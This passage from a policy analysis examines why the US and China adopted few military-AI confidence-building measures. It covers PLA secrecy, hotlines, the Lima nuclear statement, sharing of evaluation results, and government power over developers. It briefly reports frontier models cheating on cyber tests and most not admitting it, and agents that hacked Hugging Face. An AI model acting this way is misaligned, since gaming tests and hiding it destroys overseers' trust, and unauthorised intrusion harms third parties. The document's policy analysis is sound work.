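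Some American arguments for talking may make Chinese officials more suspicious. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the new US-China AI dialogue at a public event in July 2026. She said that talks show Washington where China is going with AI, and that without them the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

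## Did the Chinese military's aversion to transparency rule the measures out?

Jeannette Chu has remarked that talks could help Washington exploit China's vulnerabilities, and some Chinese strategists have long suspected something similar. One explanation for why so few AI measures were adopted is that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks openness favours the stronger side and would have turned down most of them whatever Washington offered. This reasoning predates modern AI and comes mostly from Chinese writing about nuclear weapons and encounters at sea.

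### Why a weaker state keeps quiet

Liu Huaqiu, a former vice foreign minister, and Zheng Hua, a defence researcher, made the basic argument in 1997 that a strong military advertises its power when it reveals its forces, while a weak one shows an enemy where to strike. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024) quote the argument in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the Carter Center.

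In 2021 the United States had about 5,500 nuclear warheads and China about 350. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University estimated that in 2010 China had only a 38% chance of being able to retaliate after an American first strike.

Secrecy can help the smaller force. Suppose an attacker could destroy 60 missiles in a surprise attack, and its rival has 50. If the rival publishes that number, the attacker knows it could destroy them all. If the attacker instead thinks 50 and 80 are equally likely, it faces an even chance that at least 20 missiles will survive and hit its cities. Secrecy gives the rival some of the protection that 30 more missiles would provide. A state with 80 missiles would gain by publishing its number, but if it did so only when it was strong, its silence at other times would suggest weakness. It therefore has a reason to stay silent whether it is strong or weak.

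This reasoning would suit any small nuclear power, though Western accounts often explain Chinese secrecy by quoting Sun Tzu. It also doesn't require secrecy about everything. Li Bin, another Tsinghua scholar, wrote in 2003 that China was open about its nuclear strategy and generous with site visits, but kept the size of its arsenal vague. Wu found that China gives much higher priority to conveying its intentions than to disclosing its capabilities. China's favourite example of conveying intentions is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which American experts tend to dismiss because nobody can verify it.

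The argument applies fairly well to military AI. If the navy near the disputed reef admits that its decision aid mistakes groups of small boats for an attack, the rival learns how to set off a false alarm, and perhaps how to hide a real attack among many false ones. The admission is less dangerous for a navy with many other sensors than for one that depends on the aid.

### Seatbelts for speeders

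A hotline discloses much less than an inventory of missiles, and Chinese strategists object to it for a different reason. They fear that a way to calm a crisis will encourage the United States to risk one. Economists call this moral hazard, and Freeman and McFarland (2026) titled their article *Seatbelts for Speeders* after it. Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, voiced this objection in a remark quoted by Witherspoon and colleagues, saying that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific".

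Suppose, with invented numbers, that American aircraft fly 100 patrols a year near the Chinese coast, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious clash. The expected number of clashes is then 0.1 a year. If a hotline halves the risk of each patrol and the Americans respond by flying 150 a year, the expected number falls to 0.075. The US government would call the hotline a success, but the Chinese government, which objected mainly to the patrols, would face 50 more of them each year.

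Some Chinese authors also see advantages in not answering hotline calls. *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China deliberately refuses calls "to demonstrate resolve". It also quotes Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University, who argue that hotlines cannot resolve the deeper quarrels between the two countries. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer*, by the American analysts Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum, cites a 2020 PLA textbook that advises officers handling a crisis to attach great importance to "military coercion methods". Morris and Marcrum conclude that Beijing uses hotlines to stall and to gain leverage.

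That conclusion is too sweeping about Chinese opinion. Hu Bo of Peking University writes that great powers use crisis management partly to limit each other, but he also favours a direct line between regional commanders. Liu Mei, another Chinese scholar, has called for one between the two coast guards. In 2015, Major General Yao Yunzhu of China's Academy of Military Science raised the idea of linking regional commands.

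### Who may answer the phone?

A Chinese officer who wanted to take an American call might not be allowed to. Morris and Marcrum write that senior PLA leaders cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talked to Americans without permission would risk charges of foreign influence. China's defence minister, the US defence secretary's counterpart on the hotline, has less authority than the title suggests. In 2024, according to China Brief, the minister did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

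This matters for AI incidents because the officer near the reef has a few minutes, while party leaders may need days. Goodwill in Beijing would not help unless someone had authorised an answer in advance.

But the party can evidently delegate when it wants to, as it has on China's border with India. At least six hotlines there let brigade and battalion commanders from the two sides talk immediately. The two countries agreed in 1996 to keep combat aircraft 10 kilometres from the line between their forces, and when soldiers clashed there in 2020, they fought with sticks and stones instead of guns.

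It might also help to use a text-based hotline, on which an officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying. The idea comes from Christian Ruhl, who made the 2024 request for an AI hotline, and Freeman and McFarland endorse it. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also used written messages.

### The calls and the answers

The US and Chinese militaries signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998, under which they were to meet and discuss safety at sea. That April the two governments announced a telephone link between their presidents. A line between the defence ministries followed in 2008.

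| Year | Event | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
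| 2020 | Beijing feared that President Trump would provoke a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and General Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the defence secretary's call |

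Most of these details come from Freeman and McFarland. Accounts of the delay in 2001 differ, and Morris and Marcrum put it at 24 hours. The drone case is the closest to the kind of incident the AI proposals were meant for, and nobody seems to have used the defence line.

China also suspended military talks after Pelosi's visit. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at Woodside in November 2023, and by the following November policy talks, maritime meetings and contacts between regional commanders had all resumed. The United States, too, eventually suspended all military contacts after the 2001 collision, even academic visits.

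The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, as saying that China's military "has never been interested in these channels". But in 2022, after close encounters between its space station and satellites owned by Elon Musk's company, China said it had been unable to reach the Americans and proposed a direct line for such cases. Washington denied that China had tried its official channels. Xi had also proposed military CBMs at a summit in 2013, according to Witherspoon and colleagues. After more than ten rounds of negotiation, the two militaries agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities and to follow rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The agreements are non-binding, but they are much like what the CNAS catalog proposed for uncrewed vehicles seven years later.

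The PLA's aversion has mostly shown in how China uses its communication channels. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing usually cuts communication during a crisis and then negotiates a new mechanism afterwards to repair relations. If AI had followed this pattern, the two countries would have had an AI hotline years ago, and China would not have answered it during a crisis. The PLA's attitude is therefore a good reason to doubt that such a line would work, but it does little to explain why nobody set one up before 2026.

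China Brief suggests that a refused call indicates that Beijing sees no immediate danger of escalation. Beijing did take the call in 2020, when it feared an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) similarly finds that China prefers private, direct messages when it is genuinely worried.

This habit would make a hotline much less useful to the officer near the reef. The earlier calculation assumed that a peaceful rival gives a satisfactory answer to 80% of calls. Suppose instead that it does so for only 30%, because its officers are waiting for clearance or its leaders are deliberately withholding a reply. An ignored call then raises the officer's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 27% to about 30%, instead of 60%, so silence is less alarming. But a satisfactory answer lowers the estimate only to about 20%, instead of 8%.

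### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The most important Chinese commitment on military AI before 2026 came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. The readout adds that they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that China's summary of the meeting included a similar statement on nuclear weapons.

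Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He explained in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the aim was to start with a basic principle and build on it. A reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, and he said no.

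Sullivan later gave two reasons why the one-sentence promise took more than a year to negotiate. He said that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. The first reason supports the theory of Chinese aversion, but the second is unrelated to military secrecy. Sullivan negotiated for the American side and may overstate the difficulty, but the delay is striking for a promise that disclosed no information.

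The statement commits each country only to keeping a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define human control or cover the systems that inform the decision. An AI program in an early-warning centre could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide could order a launch in response. This would not break the agreement, because a human made the decision. The statement also leaves out conventional weapons and includes no means of verification, duty to report malfunctions or date for further talks.

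A promise with these gaps fits Chinese views on transparency, since it states an intention without revealing any capability. It also fits what Witherspoon and colleagues describe as a Chinese preference for agreeing on general principles before details. This doesn't explain why China had rejected similar language in Seoul two months earlier. When a reporter asked Sullivan about that, he declined to speak for Beijing. China may have found the principle easier to accept in a bilateral deal than in a text that other governments had drafted.

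### What China proposed itself

China had offered its own principles for military AI three years before Lima, in a position paper it submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons on 13 December 2021. Xinhua (2021) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal for regulating military AI.

*Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) asks countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and warns about miscalculation and escalation. It says that weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also says governments should avoid using immature technology where the consequences could be serious, train operators, and hold policy dialogues. The paper opposes "overstretching the notion of national security"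 and man-made barriers in science and technology, which sounds like a complaint about American technology restrictions, although China wrote it before the main chip controls.

All of these requests concern conduct or intentions. China's diplomats named the danger of misreading a rival, but they did not propose that states reduce it by notifying each other of deployments, reporting accidents or explaining how they test their systems. The paper asks states to develop AI "in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The American account of the 2024 Lima meeting repeats that phrase exactly, so part of the text that Washington celebrated probably came from China.

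China has been more ambitious about civilian AI. In July 2025 it published a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its companies also release some of their strongest models for anyone to download, so foreigners can learn more about them than they could from a system card. The contrast between quite open civilians and a closed military seems to support the theory only weakly, because a new international body is not a CBM and companies release their models to attract users.

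### Is the secrecy only Chinese?

American officials keep quiet too, as the Political Declaration's narrow idea of transparency and the classified benchmarks of June 2026 show. Some American strategists even make the reverse of Liu and Zheng's argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that under past arms treaties a cheating adversary could learn more about the regulated weapons than the honest side did. They want the United States to keep its lead by denying China technology. They are arguing against binding limits, but their worry also applies to disclosure. A missile count may deter a rival without helping it build missiles, but details of an AI system could help a rival copy it, so the leader in AI may have more to lose from openness than the follower.

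The United States has also refused China's long-standing request to acknowledge that neither country could escape unacceptable damage in a nuclear war. According to Witherspoon and colleagues, it refuses partly because allies such as Japan fear that the statement would weaken America's promise to defend them. Both governments are therefore averse to some kinds of openness, China about its numbers and the United States about its intentions. In any case, neither government's account of the 2024 Geneva talks mentions an American offer to disclose anything about military AI, so nobody knows how the PLA would have answered one.

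### Where the theory fails

If the PLA was the obstacle, military measures should have failed while civilian ones went ahead. Some evidence fits this pattern. The cybercrime hotline that the United States and China opened in 2016 covers commercial theft but not military threats. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy did the preparatory work for the AI incident channel.

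Most of the evidence suggests that it did not. From 2024 onwards the two militaries had a working telephone line, regular policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, while civilian officials had nothing comparable for AI. The White House's list of the Chinese bodies at the Geneva talks doesn't include the defence ministry, yet those talks produced no procedure either. The military's secrecy cannot explain why the two countries' civilian agencies never shared a test method or a list of contacts, unless Chinese leaders saw civilian AI as a military secret. That is unlikely, because China's models can be freely downloaded.

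Contacts between the Chinese and American militaries kept growing in 2026. *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么* (2026), an article on China.com, discusses the first bilateral meeting between the PLA commander responsible for the area around Taiwan and the American commander for the Pacific. On 2 and 3 November the two militaries' crisis communication working group met in Washington. Neither Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) nor Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions AI in its account of the meeting. The American side calls the meeting annual, according to Newsroom America, but Xinhua counts it as only the fourth, and the first was in October 2020.

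China's attitude may be changing as its arsenal grows. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* describes Wu Riqiang's argument that China may soon feel secure enough to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Li Bin made a similar forecast in 2003 that did not come true, so some doubt is reasonable. But in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua says that an AI incident mechanism would not require the US and China to trust each other first. He had earlier doubted that technical work could bring stability without political trust.

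The theory also implies that China would refuse more often than other states. It has, but not by much. China endorsed one REAIM text and the United States endorsed two, and no nuclear power supported the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

Other governments did not go much further when China was absent. The states that endorsed the US Political Declaration did not agree to warn each other about autonomous deployments, though they could have done so without the PLA's consent.

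## Why were governments reluctant to share evaluation results?

One reason for governments to keep evaluation results from their rivals is that the rivals could use them. A government can use an evaluation to find a dangerous ability in a model, but the same results could show a rival how strong that model is, where it fails, and how to get more out of its own models.

If governments are reluctant to share evaluation results only because of US–China rivalry, we would expect them to share results freely with allies. Hesitation even among allies would suggest that this reluctance is a separate reason governments adopted so few confidence-building measures.

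### What a rival could learn from a test

Suppose a government laboratory wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. It builds 40 simulated company networks and hides a file in each. With plain instructions, the model reaches 11 files. The testers then give it extra software tools and several attempts at each network, and it reaches 26. Human specialists, given a week for each network, reach 30. The testers also notice that the model usually fails when a network contains decoys.

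A full report on this test would roughly follow the checklist proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of chemical and biological abilities (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025). It would describe the tasks, how testers drew out the ability (elicitation), the scores, the comparison with humans, and the results that would have ruled the danger in or out.

A rival can learn little from the score without knowing how hard the networks were, but a lot if it also has the tasks and can test its own models on them. Suppose the country's best models scored 8, 14, 20 and now 26 at six-month intervals. A rival whose best model scores 14 on the same networks then knows that it is about a year behind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a comparison of this kind. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar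 to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models, which anyone can download, had been six to ten months.

Evaluation tasks can be sensitive even without the scores. They show which attacks a government worries about. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out that estimating the danger to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A criminal could also use realistic tasks for practice.

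Elicitation methods may be the part most useful to a competitor. In the example, they account for 15 of the 26 successes, and some would probably work on the rival's models too. Bucknall and colleagues give an example of a technique that is useful for both testing and development: the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks.

The decoy problem would interest anyone who expects to be attacked with the model. Some other failures are harder to exploit. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK institute tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute could publish this without giving one developer's rivals much of an advantage, because every model tested had the fault.

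Comparing the model with specialists shows how much skilled labour it could replace. If the specialists work for an intelligence agency, the comparison also reveals how good they are.

### From shared words to full results

Governments don't have to choose between full disclosure and silence. The table lists five levels of sharing, from least to most revealing.

| Level | What passes in the cyber example | What the rival gains |
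|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | An agreed meaning for "breaking into a network without human help" | Almost nothing |
| Shared test methods, without results | Rules for building simulated networks and counting successes | A better way to test its own models |
| Summary findings | A statement that the newest model can break into poorly defended networks and that access to it is restricted | A rough idea of the other side's strength |
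| Joint tests | Both governments' testers run the model on agreed networks | A close look at the model, and perhaps at some of the methods |
| Full results | The 40 networks, the methods, every attempt, the decoy problem and the specialists' scores | An estimate of how far behind it is, and help in catching up |

The United States and China share some vocabulary. Both were among the 30 countries that contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. But they have not announced a common definition of the incidents their new channel is meant to cover.

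Allies also share test methods. Bucknall and colleagues note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used software from Britain and Singapore when it ran a trial of joint testing. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised regular exchanges on how they evaluate models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

Washington and Beijing have announced nothing similar, although proposals exist. Shoker and colleagues suggested that states share their procedures for checking AI systems instead of information about the systems themselves. A state could publish its minimum standards, or just say which capabilities need special approval and who gives it. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed common benchmarks before the May 2026 summit. Each country would test any AI used in military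 or crisis decisions for faults such as a bias towards escalation, without handing over model weights, source code or classified data.

A test of how readily models recommend force would be useful to the navies near the disputed reef. Sharing its results would also give away less than sharing those of a cyber test, because competitors do not want to copy a tendency to recommend force. Both Chinese and American models have shown this fault. In CSIS's research with the company Scale AI, an older Chinese model, Qwen2, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and two American models of similar age did so about as often.

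Allies share summary findings both publicly and secretly. Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on frontier capabilities and to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. China can read what the British institute publishes but gets no private briefing. The notification system that Lim and Kok describe would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, so Beijing might receive a summary after an accident, but not routinely.

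Joint tests are rarer. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Britain and Canada have so far agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations, and the United States and China have not announced any joint tests. Joint testing can require privileged access to models and equipment, which a hostile partner could tamper with. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments for keeping test data private, which might eventually reduce the risk of exposing the tasks.

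Full evaluation results go mainly from companies to governments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers give national safety institutes and other outside organisations many details of their tests. Britain and Canada did not promise each other full results, despite their close relationship.

### Are safety data and development data the same thing?

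In 2026, The Economist reported a reason for this caution from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology competition between the United States and China. He said that the data needed to monitor safety are hard to separate from the data useful for development. For example, a record of where a model goes wrong helps both a monitor spot danger and an engineer build a better model.

A developer could use the cyber evaluation to train its model, by letting it attack the 40 simulated networks thousands of times and reinforcing whatever brought it closer to the hidden files. The automatic scoring that makes the test cheap to run also makes this training practical. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a cyber evaluation as its example of a safety tool that others could use to train the ability it measures. Bucknall and colleagues add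 that a developer who wants a dangerous ability could use the score to track its progress even without training on the tasks.

Shoker and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in 2023. They described performance and safety as separate lines of research, which would let states cooperate on security while limiting access to performance research. For example, they classed a model's knowledge of nuclear physics as a capability and its refusal to explain how to build a bomb as a safety measure. They noted that companies were often willing to publish their safety tools because of this separation.

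Each view is right about some kinds of data. A set of questions that models should refuse to answer, compiled from public information, does little to make a model more capable. But a test of a dangerous ability is also a test of performance, so safety and performance can't be separated in the evaluations that governments worry about most. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared protocols, though they think rivals could work together on less sensitive evaluations, such as tests for false or biased content.

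Ding has also studied a Cold War case in which separation worked. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. No one has found a way to describe what an AI model can do in a cyberattack that similarly avoids revealing sensitive information.

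RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers will discover most American techniques anyway, a lead of just a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The British institute's figures strengthen this argument. If the lead in cyber abilities is only four to seven months, a leaked method that saves a rival two months removes 29% to 50% of it.

### The case for telling a rival more

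Companies already publish many of their results, which weakens a government's case for hiding headline scores more than its case for hiding methods. McCaslin and colleagues found that published reports frequently omit basic details of how developers ran their tests. Some give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got round them. Withholding results also doesn't hide what a model can do if anyone can download and test it. The British institute and CSIS both tested Chinese models without needing Beijing's own results.

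Silence can also make a rival assume the worst. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough reporting helps governments avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Suppose a rival hears only that a new model is "very good at hacking", and thinks it equally likely that the model can break into 20 or 38 of the 40 networks. A cautious planner prepares for 38. An honest report of 26 would reassure that planner a little, but it would alarm one who had expected 15.

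The planner would also have to believe the report. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and a state has at least as much reason to distort its results. They suggest that a developer let an independent body, such as a safety institute, see the details that are too sensitive to publish and then vouch for the report. That could work for a company and its own government, but the United States and China have no testing body that both trust.

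Chow reported that some former American officials, including Jeannette Chu, make the more self-interested argument that talks let Washington see China's advances and weaknesses. That gives Beijing as much reason to send people who say little as it gives Washington to attend. RAND offers a version that Chinese officials might find easier to accept, in which American officials could learn from China how an incident reporting system works in practice without asking about any model. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

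### When the partner is an ally

In September 2026 the United States applied some of the same caution to Britain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

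The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British institute named its American counterpart as a partner in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

The episode was more about access to models than sharing finished results, but joint tests depend on that access. It suggests that governments can be somewhat reluctant even when they aren't rivals, because the official talked about whose companies they were and who should test first, and didn't treat Britain as a threat. Companies hesitate too. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, as they had done in tests published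 in 2025.

Rivalry with China could still be part of the reason for caution among allies, because each partner that holds a secret is another place it can leak from. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with bodies like the British institute. Suppose each of the eleven has an independent 2% chance a year of leaking the methods it holds. The chance of at least one leak in a year rises from 2% if only one has the methods to 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, if all eleven do. A government that fears China has reason to keep that chance low, even if it trusts each ally. Criminals could also use a leak, so some of this caution would remain even if the rivalry ended.

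Reluctance to share results therefore seems to be a partly separate but fairly weak reason why governments adopted so few of the measures. It has delayed and narrowed cooperation among allies, while the United States and China have not announced any sharing of results. Rivalry is the most likely reason for that difference. Neither reluctance nor rivalry explains why the two governments have no common test procedures, since these would reveal very little.

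The British case also shows that a government's willingness to share results is not enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

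## Could governments make commitments on behalf of private AI developers?

Governments have less direct control over private AI developers than over their own armed forces, and the British institute's dependence on goodwill is one example. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships would behave near each other, each government could order its captains to comply. Private companies built some of the ships, but the navies owned them and kept the records of what went wrong. With frontier AI, the developer keeps the model, the test results and the logs that would explain an accident. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2023 that most developers are not government bodies, so many confidence-building measures would have to involve parties outside government.

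A government may fail to keep a promise to share information because private developers never gave it that information. Suppose a government promises to tell a rival about every theft of model weights, and five companies each suffer one theft. If each company has an independent 90% chance of telling the government, the chance that the government hears about all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If legal penalties raise each company's chance to 98%, the chance of hearing about all five rises to about 90%. A rival whose own spies discover an unreported theft may not believe that the government didn't know about it.

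If governments adopted few measures because they had little power over AI companies, governments with more power should have offered more commitments. Measures that require nothing from companies should also have gone ahead.

### What Washington could demand

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 entitled the US government to much of this information. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. They also had to report how they protected the model, who held its weights and how it performed in red-team tests. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule.

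Wilkinson and colleagues write that the order imposed minimal binding constraints on development. But a confidence-building measure depends more on information than on constraints, and the order covered most of what an official would need to notify another government of a training run. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes.

Voluntary agreements covered some of what the proposed measures would have required. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release, though no law required them to.

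States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. These reports go to state officials, who do not conduct foreign policy. California's law allows but does not require them to forward reports to the federal government.

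California's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents would do little to help diplomats. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the platform had been Chinese, OpenAI could have met the deadline while the Chinese government spent two weeks wondering whether the US government had ordered the attack. California's definition of a reportable incident might not even have covered the break-in, since it injured nobody.

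The federal government began asking for more in June 2026, when a new executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages early access without requiring it. The order also promises companies confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the models they share, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026). Those terms make companies more willing to cooperate, but they could also restrict what the government may tell others.

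Ten days later the government went beyond asking and used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small, government-vetted group. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion about the framework that the administration finished in August.

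Lawyers doubt that the president could have made such a system compulsory. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the June order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Lawfare that the executive branch lacks clear authority for compulsory vetting. These doubts matter much less for CBMs than for domestic regulation, because a government doesn't need the power to block a model to tell another government that someone has stolen it.

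Whether a government can make commitments for developers also depends on the kind of power it has over them. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such pressure can stop a release, but it does not produce the routine actions CBMs depend on, such as regular incident reporting. It seems to have worked best at keeping models away from other governments, as in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. The August framework is still secret, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

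Congress could settle much of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would see test results first-hand. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would both leave testing to independent organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included a duty to report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

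None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, officials would not have most of the new powers until mid-2028.

### What Brussels and Beijing could demand

The EU has the clearest legal right to incident records. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them, demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

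These duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so the EU could have a legal right to be told about an accident at an American company even when the US government does not. But the EU is a poor substitute for the two governments that most needed to talk, because it has few frontier developers of its own and the Act does not cover models used only for military purposes.

China's government has more control over its companies than either. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. Rules introduced in 2025 also require AI-generated content to be labelled. A 2017 law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and many large firms have Communist Party committees. The James Madison Institute, a free-market American think tank,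 describes the result as a state veto over which AI products citizens may use and what content those products may produce.

By the first prediction, Beijing should have been the readiest to offer incident notices or test results, but it offered neither. One possible reason is that its filings mostly concern content, such as political statements, so officials may know less about a model's ability to attack computer networks than their legal power suggests. They also cannot easily track what people do with a Chinese model after downloading it. But the government could have asked its developers about both.

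Chinese companies have not filled the gap themselves. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the first trip of its kind in seven years. The delegation met officials and scholars but could not get meetings with some of the leading technology companies, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the lack of meetings "itself a data point".

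The refusals are hard to interpret. Analysts told Razdan that they reflected Beijing's more selective approach to AI diplomacy. If so, the state can commit its companies, at least to keeping silent. But the companies also had their own reasons to stay away. The delegation was collecting material for a report to Congress, and it arrived as American officials were accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model.

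### The gap in money, expertise and authority

Wilkinson and colleagues make the most general argument that governments could not have done more. They say governments lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to evaluate private models independently or compel disclosure. Regulators therefore rely on what developers report about themselves or the access they choose to give.

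Industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest data-centre companies at $527 billion worldwide. The head of OpenAI had projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, and Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years. At about $1.30 to the pound, the data-centre companies were due to spend roughly 8,000 times the British institute's average annual funding.

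That ratio overstates the problem, because most of the $527 billion pays for chips and buildings, and a government can test a model without building the data centre that runs it. The British institute has a small budget, yet it has tested leading models for cheating and compared the cyber abilities of Chinese and American models. A lack of skilled staff probably limits governments more than a lack of computing power, since the companies can outbid any ministry for those people.

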